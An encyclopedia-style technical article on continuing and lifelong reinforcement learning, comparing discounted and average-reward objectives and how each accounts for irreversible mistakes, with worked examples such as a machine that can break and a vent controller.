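# Continuing and lifelong formulations of reinforcement learning, and whether they account for irreversible mistakes

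## Episodes, resets and tasks that never end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number as its reward. Over many steps, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward, without being shown which actions are right. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots and language models.

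Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can start again, as when it loses a game and the next one opens on a fresh board. Continuing and lifelong formulations drop this assumption. The agent has one unbroken run of experience, and what it does early on may determine what it can still achieve later. One would therefore expect these formulations to account for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as crashing an aircraft or wrecking a machine, but whether they do depends on each formulation's objective, its assumptions about the environment, and its measure of success.

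### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule that gives the reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Anything in the past that still affects what happens next must therefore be part of the state. For example, a machine's state must include its accumulated wear if wear affects the chance of a breakdown. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state.

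If the agent already knows the transition and reward rules, finding a good policy is a planning problem, and the difficulty is computational. In reinforcement learning proper, the agent doesn't know the rules at first and has to learn them by acting, so it gives up some reward to get information.

The simplest way to divide this experience is into episodes, which are stretches of interaction that end. In a board game, the position is the state, the moves are the actions, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Each game is an episode. After an episode, the agent goes back to a start state. This is called a reset, and the agent does not bring it about by its own ordinary actions. In chess, no sequence of legal moves leads from checkmate back to the opening position, so somebody has to set up the board again.

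Cooling a data centre is a continuing task, meaning that the interaction goes on without end and does not divide into episodes. The controller keeps adjusting pumps and fans as heat arrives, and today's decisions affect tomorrow's temperatures. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, list data-centre temperature control, routing internet packets and managing warehouse stock as tasks in which the agent learns over a single lifetime. They add that many supposedly episodic problems have episodes so long that one should think of the problems as effectively continuing.

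Systems similar to the example have been tested in practice. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane at two commercial facilities, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The case of Google's own data centres is less certain, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves them out of its count of confirmed applications until a public first-hand source establishes that they used a reinforcement-learning controller rather than some other predictive method.

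### Three ways of adding up reward

An endless task needs some way of turning an endless stream of rewards into a number, because the plain sum can grow without limit. The commonest device is the discounted sum. Write R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and choose a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

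With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps after the first counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives an equivalent interpretation in which the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step and no reward follows. Naik and colleagues think discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks, at least when the agent cannot represent every policy exactly.

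Their preferred alternative is the average reward, also called the gain. It is the long-run reward per step of a policy π started in state s, with E standing for the expected value:

g(π, s) = lim (n → ∞) (1/n) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

The formula includes the starting state s because in some environments a policy's gain depends on where the agent begins. Authors drop the s when every starting state gives a policy the same gain.

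Both quantities grade a policy. To grade a learner, whose policy changes as it goes, theorists use regret, the reward an agent falls short of a stated standard of comparison. Over T steps, with stars marking the rewards of the comparison policy,

Regret(T) = E[R*₁ + … + R*_T] − E[R₁ + … + R_T]

The standard of comparison varies between papers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the agent with the best policy available to someone who already knows the environment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a mentor, who may be imperfect, and starts both from the same state. A learner usually counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average shortfall per step approaches zero. What this success means depends heavily on where the comparison policy starts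 and whether the agent's earlier mistakes affect it too.

### What a reset does for safety

Resets limit how much reward an agent can lose through any one mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no episode lasts longer than H steps, the agent can lose at most H in one episode. An agent that wrecks a simulated car at the first corner begins the next episode with an intact car on the start line. If it wrecks the car fifty times before it learns to take corners, it loses at most 50H to those wrecks, however many episodes follow.

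If there is no reset and a mistake at step t permanently lowers the rate of reward the agent can achieve by some amount d, then by step T the agent has lost roughly d × (T − t) in reward. This loss keeps growing with T, and no finite period of good behaviour afterwards makes up for it. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which does not compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. They argue that assuming errors are recoverable lets learning algorithms "cheerfully try all possible behaviors".

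However, a reset limits the loss from a mistake only as measured by the agent's reward. Somebody still has to fetch the robot, and the reward doesn't include that labour. Dai notes that operators in robotics laboratories replace worn parts and clear workspaces between trials, and he describes this as forgiving the agent's mistakes by means the agent itself lacks. He proposes making the reset an explicit action and judging algorithms partly by how seldom they use it, since the finished controller will have no operator to help it.

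How a theory represents the end of an episode also matters. In the usual notation, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an episode ends when the agent enters a terminal or absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0. Taken on its own, that is a fair description of death. It is harmless because another episode follows, which the notation leaves out. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) includes the next episode by treating the last move of an episode as an ordinary transition back to the start state, with a discount factor of 0 on that transition so that no later reward counts towards the earlier episode. The agent's experience is then a single endless stream. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that terminal states recur in such a stream, so the agent can always re-enter the environment in which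 it learns, even if the formal problem describes a single attempt.

A continuing task can still include resets. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) includes an early step that turns simulated robot tasks into continuing ones but keeps the resets that follow a fall. Similarly, in one group of experiments in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, by Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), a robot that is about to fall goes back to the start and loses 10 points. The task is continuing because rewards after the reset count, but the penalty for falling is still fixed. Wan and colleagues also consider agents that decide when to reset, such as a cleaning robot that gets tangled in cables and asks someone to put it back on its dock.

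### Never revisited, never left, never made good

Discussions of irreversibility run together three things that come apart quite easily.

Agents very often leave a state and never return to it, usually without harm. Naik and colleagues observe that in a continuing task the agent may never see its start state again, and they call a state transient if the agent visits it only a finite number of times. Plaut and colleagues hold that in the real world the exact same state never appears twice. If so, every action, good or bad, is irreversible in the limited sense that the agent never returns to the exact state it was in before.

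Some states, or sets of states, are absorbing, meaning that the agent cannot leave them. These need not be bad either. In Dai's example, nobody can unmix cream from coffee, but whoever poured it wanted it mixed. An absorbing state that gives the highest possible reward forever would be an excellent outcome. The term "absorbing" also covers what the safety literature calls "fatal states", a phrase that *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) adopts, so it does not distinguish good states from bad ones.

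Whether an agent can make up for a loss depends on reward. Dai defines an environment as recoverable if the best achievable gain is the same from every state, and irrecoverable otherwise. An environment is irrecoverable, for example, if the agent can drop a glass and has only glue to mend it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives another example, in which a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm can still move freely among many states, but it cannot finish the job from any of them. Here, a trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave and whose best achievable gain is lower than what the agent could have achieved before entering.

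In a finite decision process, an agent that could return to its earlier state for certain could resume its earlier policy there, and its long-run average reward would be no worse. A permanent loss therefore implies that there is no sure way back, but the lack of a way back does not imply a loss. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) comes close to conflating the two. It calls an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, and glosses this condition about reaching states as a claim about recovering from mistakes: "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The condition works well enough as a sufficient one, and in the paper's examples (a model helicopter that cannot recover by itself after crashing, a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out) getting stuck also means being worse off. Dai objects that a test of this kind is too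 narrow, because it ignores whether the agent could earn the same rewards somewhere else.

"Recoverable" means only that the agent can regain its old rate of reward. It never gets back the reward it missed in the meantime. That loss disappears from the average only because it is finite and the average is taken over infinitely many steps.

### A machine that can break

A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. An agent runs a machine that starts in working order. At each step, the agent chooses between careful work and fast work. Careful work gives a reward of 0.8 and never damages the machine. Fast work gives a reward of 1, but each use has a 0.01 probability of breaking the machine. The agent still receives the reward of 1 on the step when the machine breaks. From the next step on, the machine stays broken forever and the reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

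The broken state is a trap because the agent cannot leave it and careful work would have kept earning a reward of 0.8. If the machine has an hour meter and its reading is part of the state, no state ever recurs under either kind of work. But an agent that keeps working carefully loses no reward by being unable to return to an earlier state.

In a variant, a repair restores the machine to its original working condition after k steps, and the reward is 0 at each of those steps. The state has to record how long the machine has been down to keep the process Markov. The repair is a reset because it doesn't depend on what the agent does, but the task is still a continuing one and the k zeros count in full toward the return. A breakdown is minor when k is small and serious when k is large, but it isn't permanent for any finite k.

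An agent that knows all these numbers only has to plan, but a learner does not know the 0.01 and can find it out only by working fast. With repairs, it can break the machine a few hundred times and get a decent estimate, whereas without them it will see at most one breakdown, and by then the estimate is useless to it. Plaut and colleagues reduce this to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a similar pair of environments, where any policy has regret proportional to T in at least one of them. To prove a better guarantee, the theorist has to assume something that lets the agent recover.

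Plaut and colleagues think that nearly all of learning theory assumes, in some form, that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Besides periodic resets, they name environments in which the agent can always find its way back, and definitions of regret that measure only how well it does from the state it has already reached. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by admitting only environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. Wan and colleagues made a similar choice in their experiments without resets. They used simulated robots that could in principle get out of any bad position, and left out the one-legged Hopper because it cannot stand up again after falling. Removing episodes from the theory may therefore not be enough to bring permanent loss into it, since another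 assumption may still rule that loss out.

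## The case against discounting in continuing tasks

Researchers have fast, general methods for finding the best discounted policy in any finite decision process whose rules they know. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that these methods need no assumption about how the states connect, so they work even where there are traps. Naik and colleagues' objection is about ranking policies rather than about traps. But the choice of objective also determines how much a permanent loss counts against a policy, and under discounting that amount depends on γ.

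### Policies that cannot be ranked

Write v(π, s) for the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. This is the value of s under π. On the usual definition, a policy π* is optimal if

v(π*, s) ≥ v(π, s) for every state s and every policy π.

Policies are compared by their discounted values in each state, so each of two policies may have the higher value in some states. Naik's (2024) guest lecture, *Demystifying Discounting*, gives an example with four states in which each policy has the higher value in two, so neither is better overall. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

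The gaps in the ordering of policies cause no problem if the agent can store a separate action for every state. In a finite decision process, some policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. The agent can reach this policy gradually, because switching to an action that looks better in one state never lowers the value of any other state.

Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, a compact formula such as a neural network, with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The formula can produce only some policies, and the optimal one is usually not among them. Naik and colleagues argue that there is usually no best policy among those it can produce for the agent to fall back on.

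A controller that operates a building's vents shows why. Day and night each last one step and alternate regardless of the controller's actions. Opening the vents gives a reward of 1 by day and 0 at night, and closing them gives 0 by day and 1.05 at night. The best policy opens them by day and closes them at night, but this controller has no clock and cannot detect whether it is day or night, so it must behave the same way in both. With γ = 0.9, its two simplest policies compare as follows.

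| Policy | Value by day | Value at night | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always closed | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Choosing at random doesn't help, because opening the vents more often raises the value by day and lowers it at night. For every policy the controller can represent, another has a higher value in one of the two states. Average reward assigns each policy a single number, which is highest for keeping the vents closed.

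### Turning many values into one

An obvious repair is to take a weighted average of the values, with a weight μ(s) on each state:

J(π) = Σₛ μ(s) v(π, s)

The weights could be the probabilities of starting in each state. Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because it gives too much importance to the early part of a long life, and the agent may spend nearly all its time in states very different from the ones it started in. They also consider arbitrary weights, which for a fixed γ amount to testing the agent on a different problem with the same transitions but other start states. Somebody also has to give the agent these weights because it can't observe them.

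The weights that suit a continuing task best are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state under the policy in question. Call these shares d(s). Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, work out what happens then, assuming that each policy leads to the same long-run shares from any starting state. Let r(s) be the expected reward for one step from s under the policy, and P(s, s′) the probability that the next state is s′. A state's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of wherever the agent goes next, so

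J(π) = Σₛ d(s) r(s) + γ Σₛ d(s) Σₛ′ P(s, s′) v(π, s′)

The first term is the gain g(π), since it averages the one-step reward over the time spent in each state. In the second term, moving forward one step leaves the long-run shares unchanged, so Σₛ d(s) P(s, s′) is just d(s′). Therefore

J(π) = g(π) + γ J(π), and so J(π) = g(π) / (1 − γ)

The discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same constant, so it never changes their order, even if it is 0. In the vents example with γ = 0.9, the two states each take up half the time. The average value is 5.00 for always open and 5.25 for always closed, each ten times the policy's average reward.

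In an endless stream of rewards, each reward counts in full towards the discounted sum that begins at its own step, γ times towards the sum that begins one step earlier, γ² times towards the one before that, and so on. So every reward ends up with the same total weight, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues add that the result holds for any fixed set of weights on future steps with a finite sum, not just geometric ones.

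### An immediate reward against a larger delayed one

Naik and colleagues give an example in which discounted algorithms fail to maximise average reward for some values of γ. The agent has a choice only in state 0. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 after a delay of five steps. Suppose that both routes take five steps to return to state 0, with the reward of 2 arriving on the fifth. The left route then averages 0.2 per step and the right route averages 0.4.

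From state 0, repeating the left route is worth 1/(1 − γ⁵) and repeating the right route is worth 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵). The right route is worth more only when 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.841. Common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the discounted value of each action and mostly take the one with the highest estimate in the current state. With γ = 0.8, such an agent goes left forever and gets half the reward it could.

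The identity still holds. At γ = 0.8, the value averaged over all the states visited is 1 for the left route and 2 for the right. The agent chooses the wrong route because it compares the two only at state 0, where the delayed reward is furthest away, and ignores the time it would spend in states close to the reward on the right route. Xu and colleagues make the general point that the share of time spent in each state depends on the policy, as the values do, so the policy with the highest value in every state need not have the highest average value over the states it visits.

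This example supports the complaint that γ changes which behaviour counts as best. That complaint differs from the one about partial orders, because here the agent can represent both routes. The change is a problem only if nobody actually prefers the earlier reward. A firm that pays interest on its debts may well prefer it, and Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish such applications from those in which γ is an artificial device for keeping an algorithm stable.

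### Defences of the discounted objective

The simplest defence is that weighting by start states defines an optimisation problem. It gives each policy one number, which an algorithm can raise by adjusting the policy's parameters. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) writes this objective as 1/(1 − γ) times an average of one-step rewards, with each state weighted by the share of time spent there and later steps counting for less. This definition doesn't require the agent to represent every policy. Under this objective, if the vents controller starts by day and γ is 0.9, it should keep the vents open.

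I think this defence refutes the claim in the title of Naik and colleagues' paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, but not the paper's argument.

They had considered start-state weights and rejected them as unsuitable for a long-lived agent, a judgement that reflects their view of the agent's purpose. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adopts the start-state objective because most practical users want a single good policy at the end of training. It also concedes that learning under this objective requires resets to the start state, unless one makes strong assumptions about the transitions. An agent that is never reset could therefore be given this objective but generally could not learn under it.

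Another defence of discounting treats γ as a property of the task, not a choice, using Dai's reading of 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at each step. If a task has a constant 1% chance of ending at each step, then γ = 0.99 is correct. But such a task isn't continuing, since it lasts 100 steps on average. If a data centre's owners intend to cool it indefinitely, using γ = 0.99 means planning as if the cooling had a 1% chance of stopping at each step, which nobody expects.

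Some theorists, including Pitis (2019) and Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), have also derived discounting from axioms on preferences. Roughly, they require preferences to be consistent over time, so that how an agent ranks two futures now fits with how it will rank them a step later. Under suitable axioms, the value of a future is its first reward plus some factor times the value of the rest. This gives discounting a better foundation than convenience. But the result applies to futures that begin from a given point, so it can be used to rank two policies only once their starting point is fixed. Ranking policies within a restricted class therefore still requires weights on the start states, and it is disputed whether such weights suit a long-lived agent.

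The way researchers evaluate algorithms is some evidence against the discounted objective. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms optimise a discounted sum, while researchers report total or average reward when testing them. It describes discounting as a crutch for reaching long-term average performance. If so, the practical question is whether some value of γ produces the right behaviour, which is harder to find out when mistakes are permanent.

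### The price of a trap

In the machine example, careful work pays 0.8 at every step. Its discounted value is 0.8/(1 − γ). Fast work pays 1 for as long as the machine lasts, and the machine survives each use with probability 0.99, so its value is

1 + 0.99γ + (0.99γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99γ)

The risk of breakdown thus has the same effect as a second discount factor of 0.99.

| γ | Careful work | Fast work | Better choice |
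|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 9.17 | Fast |
| 0.9615 | 20.8 | 20.8 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 80.0 | 50.3 | Careful |
| 0.999 | 800.0 | 91.0 | Careful |

An agent with γ = 0.9 calculates correctly when it chooses to work fast, even though the machine will break and never be repaired. Taking one fast step before working carefully forever gains 0.2 but carries a 0.01 chance of losing all future careful work. That work is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the expected loss is only 0.072. At γ = 0.99, the expected loss rises to 0.792 and the fast step is no longer worth it.

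Without discounting, fast work has an expected total of 100 over all time, and careful work overtakes it after 125 steps. The loss then grows without limit, but the discounted agent's estimate of it is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the discounted value of any future is at most R/(1 − γ), so the estimated loss from any trap is too. Resets limit the loss in one episode in a similar way, with the episode's length in place of 1/(1 − γ). However, discounting shrinks the estimated loss without restoring the machine, as a reset would.

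A low γ also makes a long interruption count almost as much as a permanent one. In the variant where a repair restores the machine after k steps, a breakdown reduces the discounted return of an agent that would otherwise work carefully by 0.8 × (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For k = 50 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 7.96, compared with 8 if the machine stays broken forever. At γ = 0.99, the losses are 31.6 and 80. Delay shrinks the loss further. If an action now will permanently break the machine in 100 steps, the discounted loss at γ = 0.9 is about 0.0002.

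Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, gives the example of a Mars rover that hits a rock, damages a sensor and has to use the damaged sensor on every later excursion. If the damage lowers its reward by d per step, the discounted loss from the accident is at most d/(1 − γ), however many years the rover keeps driving.

The same limit can make it optimal never to reach a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of six positions with the goal at one end. Every step before the goal has a positive cost. Without discounting, an agent that never reaches the goal accumulates infinite cost, so any route to the goal with a finite cost is better. Discounting makes that total finite, so if the route to the goal has a high enough cost, the agent does better by going to the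 other end and staying there.

With γ = 0.9, fast work scores higher than careful work under the usual discounted objective, but averaging the same discounted values over the states each policy visits in the long run reverses the ranking. Fast work eventually breaks the machine, and the agent then stays in the broken state. The long-run share of time with a working machine is therefore 0, so fast work scores 0 at every γ. Careful work that starts with an intact machine scores 0.8/(1 − γ).

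### A discount factor near enough to 1

In both the two-route example and the machine example, the choice flips once and then stays the same for every higher γ. More generally, by a theorem Blackwell published in 1962, every finite decision process has at least one policy that is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the highest gain obtainable from every starting state, even if the process contains traps. A policy with the highest gain isn't always Blackwell optimal, because rewards earned in a finite time don't affect the long-run average. A policy that wastes its first thousand steps may still have the highest possible gain, but it isn't Blackwell optimal if the agent could have used those steps better.

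Grand-Clément and Petrik give the proof. For a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero for every γ, it crosses zero only finitely many times. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a last crossing, after which the ranking of the policies in each state stays the same. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the result as dividing the range of γ into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The machine example has two segments, which meet at γ = 0.9615.

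A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, but other policies might tie with it at a particular γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define a threshold above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and prove that it always exists for finite processes. They give an upper bound on this threshold, using a result on how close together two roots of a polynomial can lie. The bound requires rational rewards and probabilities, but it holds regardless of which states can be reached from which. A planner with a full model can therefore pick a γ that is certain to be high enough, even in an environment with traps. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the work on such bounds to two-player games.

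With function approximation, raising γ may not settle which policy is better. In the vents example, keeping the vents closed becomes better in both states once γ exceeds about 0.952. But if closing them at night gave a reward of exactly 1, each policy would have the higher value in one of the two states at every γ below 1. Ranking policies by a single start-state value avoids this, because the ranking of finitely many policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that Blackwell-optimal policies exist for restricted finite classes. In its setting, language models are trained to answer correctly at the shortest length. A low γ can then favour policies that give up some chance of success for speed, and a γ close enough to 1 rules them out.

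Naik and colleagues see two obstacles for a learner. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the learner doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, add that the differences between actions may become too small to detect with function approximation. In the two-route example at γ = 0.99, one wrong turn lowers the discounted return by 0.92, compared with a value of about 39 for state 0.

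Later work has reduced instability at high discount factors. Much of a discounted value is a constant, g(π)/(1 − γ), that doesn't affect which action is best. For a policy that earns 1 per step, this constant is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. In his lecture, Naik recommends subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which removes the constant. He reports that Q-learning with this change remained stable at high discount factors in a queueing task, a simple game called PuckWorld and a pendulum task.

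The unknown threshold is harder to get round, and traps make it worse. If the machine breaks with probability p at each fast use, the two kinds of work are equally good at

γ = 1/(1 + 4p)

This gives a threshold of 0.9615 for p = 0.01, 0.996 for p = 0.001, and 0.9996 for p = 0.0001. The rarer the permanent breakdown, the closer γ must be to 1 before the agent avoids it. But if p is exactly 0, fast work is best at every γ and there is no threshold to exceed. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) notes that the threshold can jump like this when the decision process changes only slightly, which makes it awkward to use when the process is uncertain. A machine with p = 0.001 survives being worked fast a thousand times more than a third of the time, so a learner that has seen no breakdown by then cannot tell from its experience whether p is 0 or 0.001, or how high γ has to be.

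## How average reward is defined and learned

An agent that maximises average reward needs no discount factor, so its designer doesn't have to guess how close to 1 to set it. For a planner that knows the rules of its environment, this also fixes the weight given to a trap, since the average fully reflects a permanent loss of reward but is unaffected by a temporary one.

### Gain and bias

Knowing a policy's gain isn't enough to choose between actions. An agent also has to know how much better it is to be in one state than in another when both lead to the same long-run rate. The bias measures this. If a policy π has the same gain g from every state, its bias in state s is the total by which its rewards exceed the gain:

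h(π, s) = E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + (R₃ − g) + …]

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent loops through three states, A, B and C. The agent receives a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two steps, so the gain is 1. Starting from A, the running total of reward minus gain cycles through 2, 1 and 0 and never settles. The usual remedy is to average the running totals, which gives a bias of 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C.

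Gain and bias satisfy an equation that Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, call the Poisson equation. With r(s) for the expected reward of one step and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving to s′, both under π,

g + h(π, s) = r(s) + Σₛ′ P(s, s′) h(π, s′)

For state A in the loop, both sides equal 2.

To find the best policy, replace the policy's own action by the best available one. When every state has the same best achievable gain, this gives the average-reward Bellman equation:

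g + h(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

The unknowns in the equation are a single number g and a number h(s) for each state. Wan, Yu and Sutton (2024) state the standard facts about its solutions in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes*. In every solution, g is the best achievable gain, and a policy that takes a maximising action in each state achieves it. Adding a constant to every h(s) gives another solution, so only the differences in h between states matter.

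### When the best gain depends on the state

A single g cannot describe the machine example, where the best achievable gain is 0.8 while the machine works and 0 once it has broken. Howard introduced the average-reward setting in 1960, and Puterman's textbook of 1994 gives the equations for the general, multichain class of environments, in which the gain may differ from state to state. There are two of them, one for the gain and one for the bias:

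Gain equation: g(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

Bias equation: g(s) + h(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) }

Here A(s) contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation, so an action that lowers the expected gain of the next state is excluded regardless of its reward. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also puts continuation gains first and uses rewards and biases only to break ties. Dai uses the multichain class to model irrecoverable actions.

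In the machine example, the broken state has a gain of 0. From the working state, careful work always leads back to the working state, so its expected gain is g(working), while fast work has an expected gain of only 0.99 × g(working). Since g(working) is above 0, fast work fails the gain equation, which does not include its extra reward of 0.2. Only careful work remains, so the bias equation becomes g + h = 0.8 + h and the gain is 0.8.

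An agent that always works fast has a gain of 0, because its expected total reward of 100 averages to 0 over an infinite future. Taking one fast step and then working carefully forever lowers the expected gain from 0.8 to 0.792, and no later behaviour can raise it back.

If a repair takes k steps, every state has the same best gain, so the gain equation no longer rules out any action. Under fast work, the machine lasts 100 steps on average and earns 100, then earns nothing during the k-step repair, so the gain is 100/(100 + k).

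| Repair time k | Gain of fast work | Gain of careful work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.8 | Fast |
| 25 | 0.800 | 0.8 | Equal |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.8 | Careful |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.8 | Careful |
| Never repaired | 0 | 0.8 | Careful |

Fast work earns a higher average reward whenever the repair takes fewer than 25 steps. The bias equation also gives this threshold. A careful worker loses 0.8k in reward during a repair of k steps, so a 1% risk of a breakdown reduces expected reward by 0.008k, which equals the extra 0.2 from fast work when k = 25.

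Planning for average reward with a known model therefore fully accounts for a trap. Even if the probability of breakdown were one in a billion, careful work would still have the higher gain, whereas a discounted planner would choose it only with a γ extremely close to 1.

This may be too strict. If each fast step gave a reward of a million instead of 1, fast work would yield an expected 100 million before the machine broke. Its gain would still be 0, so the planner would still choose careful work at 0.8 a step, a choice few owners would agree with. The gain measures only the permanent rate of reward, and any difference in that rate, however small, eventually outweighs any fixed sum.

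### Finite losses and the criteria that count them

The same property means that a temporary loss does not affect the gain. Suppose a machine is down at the start, and the agent can choose a repair that takes 10 steps or one that takes a million. If it works carefully afterwards, its gain is 0.8 either way. The slow repair forgoes nearly 800,000 in reward, but a planner that considers only the gain has no reason to avoid it. Repeated losses do lower the gain, as when an agent keeps breaking the machine.

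Bias optimality can distinguish between policies with the same gain. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) defines a policy as bias-optimal if it has the best gain and, among the stationary policies with the best gain, the highest bias in every state. In the repair example, the bias of the initial broken state is −8 with the quick repair and −800,000 with the slow one, so only the quick repair is bias-optimal.

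Bias also measures how much is at stake in mistakes that an agent can recover from. Boone and Zhang use the span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias under the best policy. For a machine that takes 1,000 steps to repair, the span is 800, which is the reward lost by starting with the machine newly broken rather than working. A single fast step lowers expected reward by 7.8, which is a 1% chance of losing 800 minus the extra 0.2 gained. As the repair time grows, the span grows without limit.

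Solving the bias equation isn't always enough to find a bias-optimal policy. Suppose there are two identical machines, each giving a reward of 0.8 for careful work, and walking from one to the other takes a step and gives no reward. The agent should stay where it is, but any two values for the machines that differ by at most 0.8 solve the equation. If they differ by exactly 0.8, walking to the machine with the higher value ties with staying, even though it loses 0.8 in reward. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* excludes such solutions by adding an equation in which −h replaces the reward. This determines the true biases, which here are 0 for both machines.

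Veinott's discount-sensitive criteria, from the 1960s, continue the sequence. They start from a way of splitting up the discounted value that goes back to Blackwell's paper of 1962 and that Naik and colleagues use in *Reward Centering*:

v(π, s) = g/(1 − γ) + h(π, s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

For fast work on the unrepaired machine, the gain is 0 and the bias is 100. At γ = 0.999, the discounted value is 91.0, so the error is −9.0.

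Near γ = 1, one can write the error as a series in rising powers of 1 − γ. Comparing two policies then works like comparing two words in a dictionary. The gain decides unless it ties, then the bias decides, then the coefficient of 1 − γ, and so on. Veinott calls a policy π* n-discount optimal if, for every policy π and state s,

lim inf (γ → 1) (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ [v(π*, s) − v(π, s)] ≥ 0

Setting n = −1 gives gain optimality and n = 0 gives bias optimality. Each higher n adds one more term to the comparison. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 and then 0, another gives 0 and then 1, and both continue identically. They have the same gain and bias, but the route with the earlier reward is better under the criterion with n = 1. In a finite process, a policy that meets the criterion for every n is Blackwell optimal.

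These criteria count finite losses only when comparing policies with the same gain. Under all of them, careful work still ranks above the 100 million from the imaginary fast machine.

### Learning the gain from experience

A learner doesn't know p or r, so it must estimate the gain and the biases together from the rewards it receives. Schwartz's R-learning, from 1993, was among the earliest algorithms to do so. It keeps a value for each state-action pair and a separate estimate of the average reward, which it subtracts from each reward. According to Xu and colleagues, R-learning updates this estimate only after the agent takes the action it currently rates best, so that exploratory actions don't distort it. Schwartz did not prove that the estimates converge.

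Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar proved convergence in 2001 for a family of algorithms called RVI Q-learning, named after relative value iteration, an older planning method. Biases are fixed only up to a constant, which can be chosen freely. RVI Q-learning uses a reference, such as the table entry for one state and action, and subtracts its current value where R-learning would subtract the average. When learning is complete, the reference value equals the gain.

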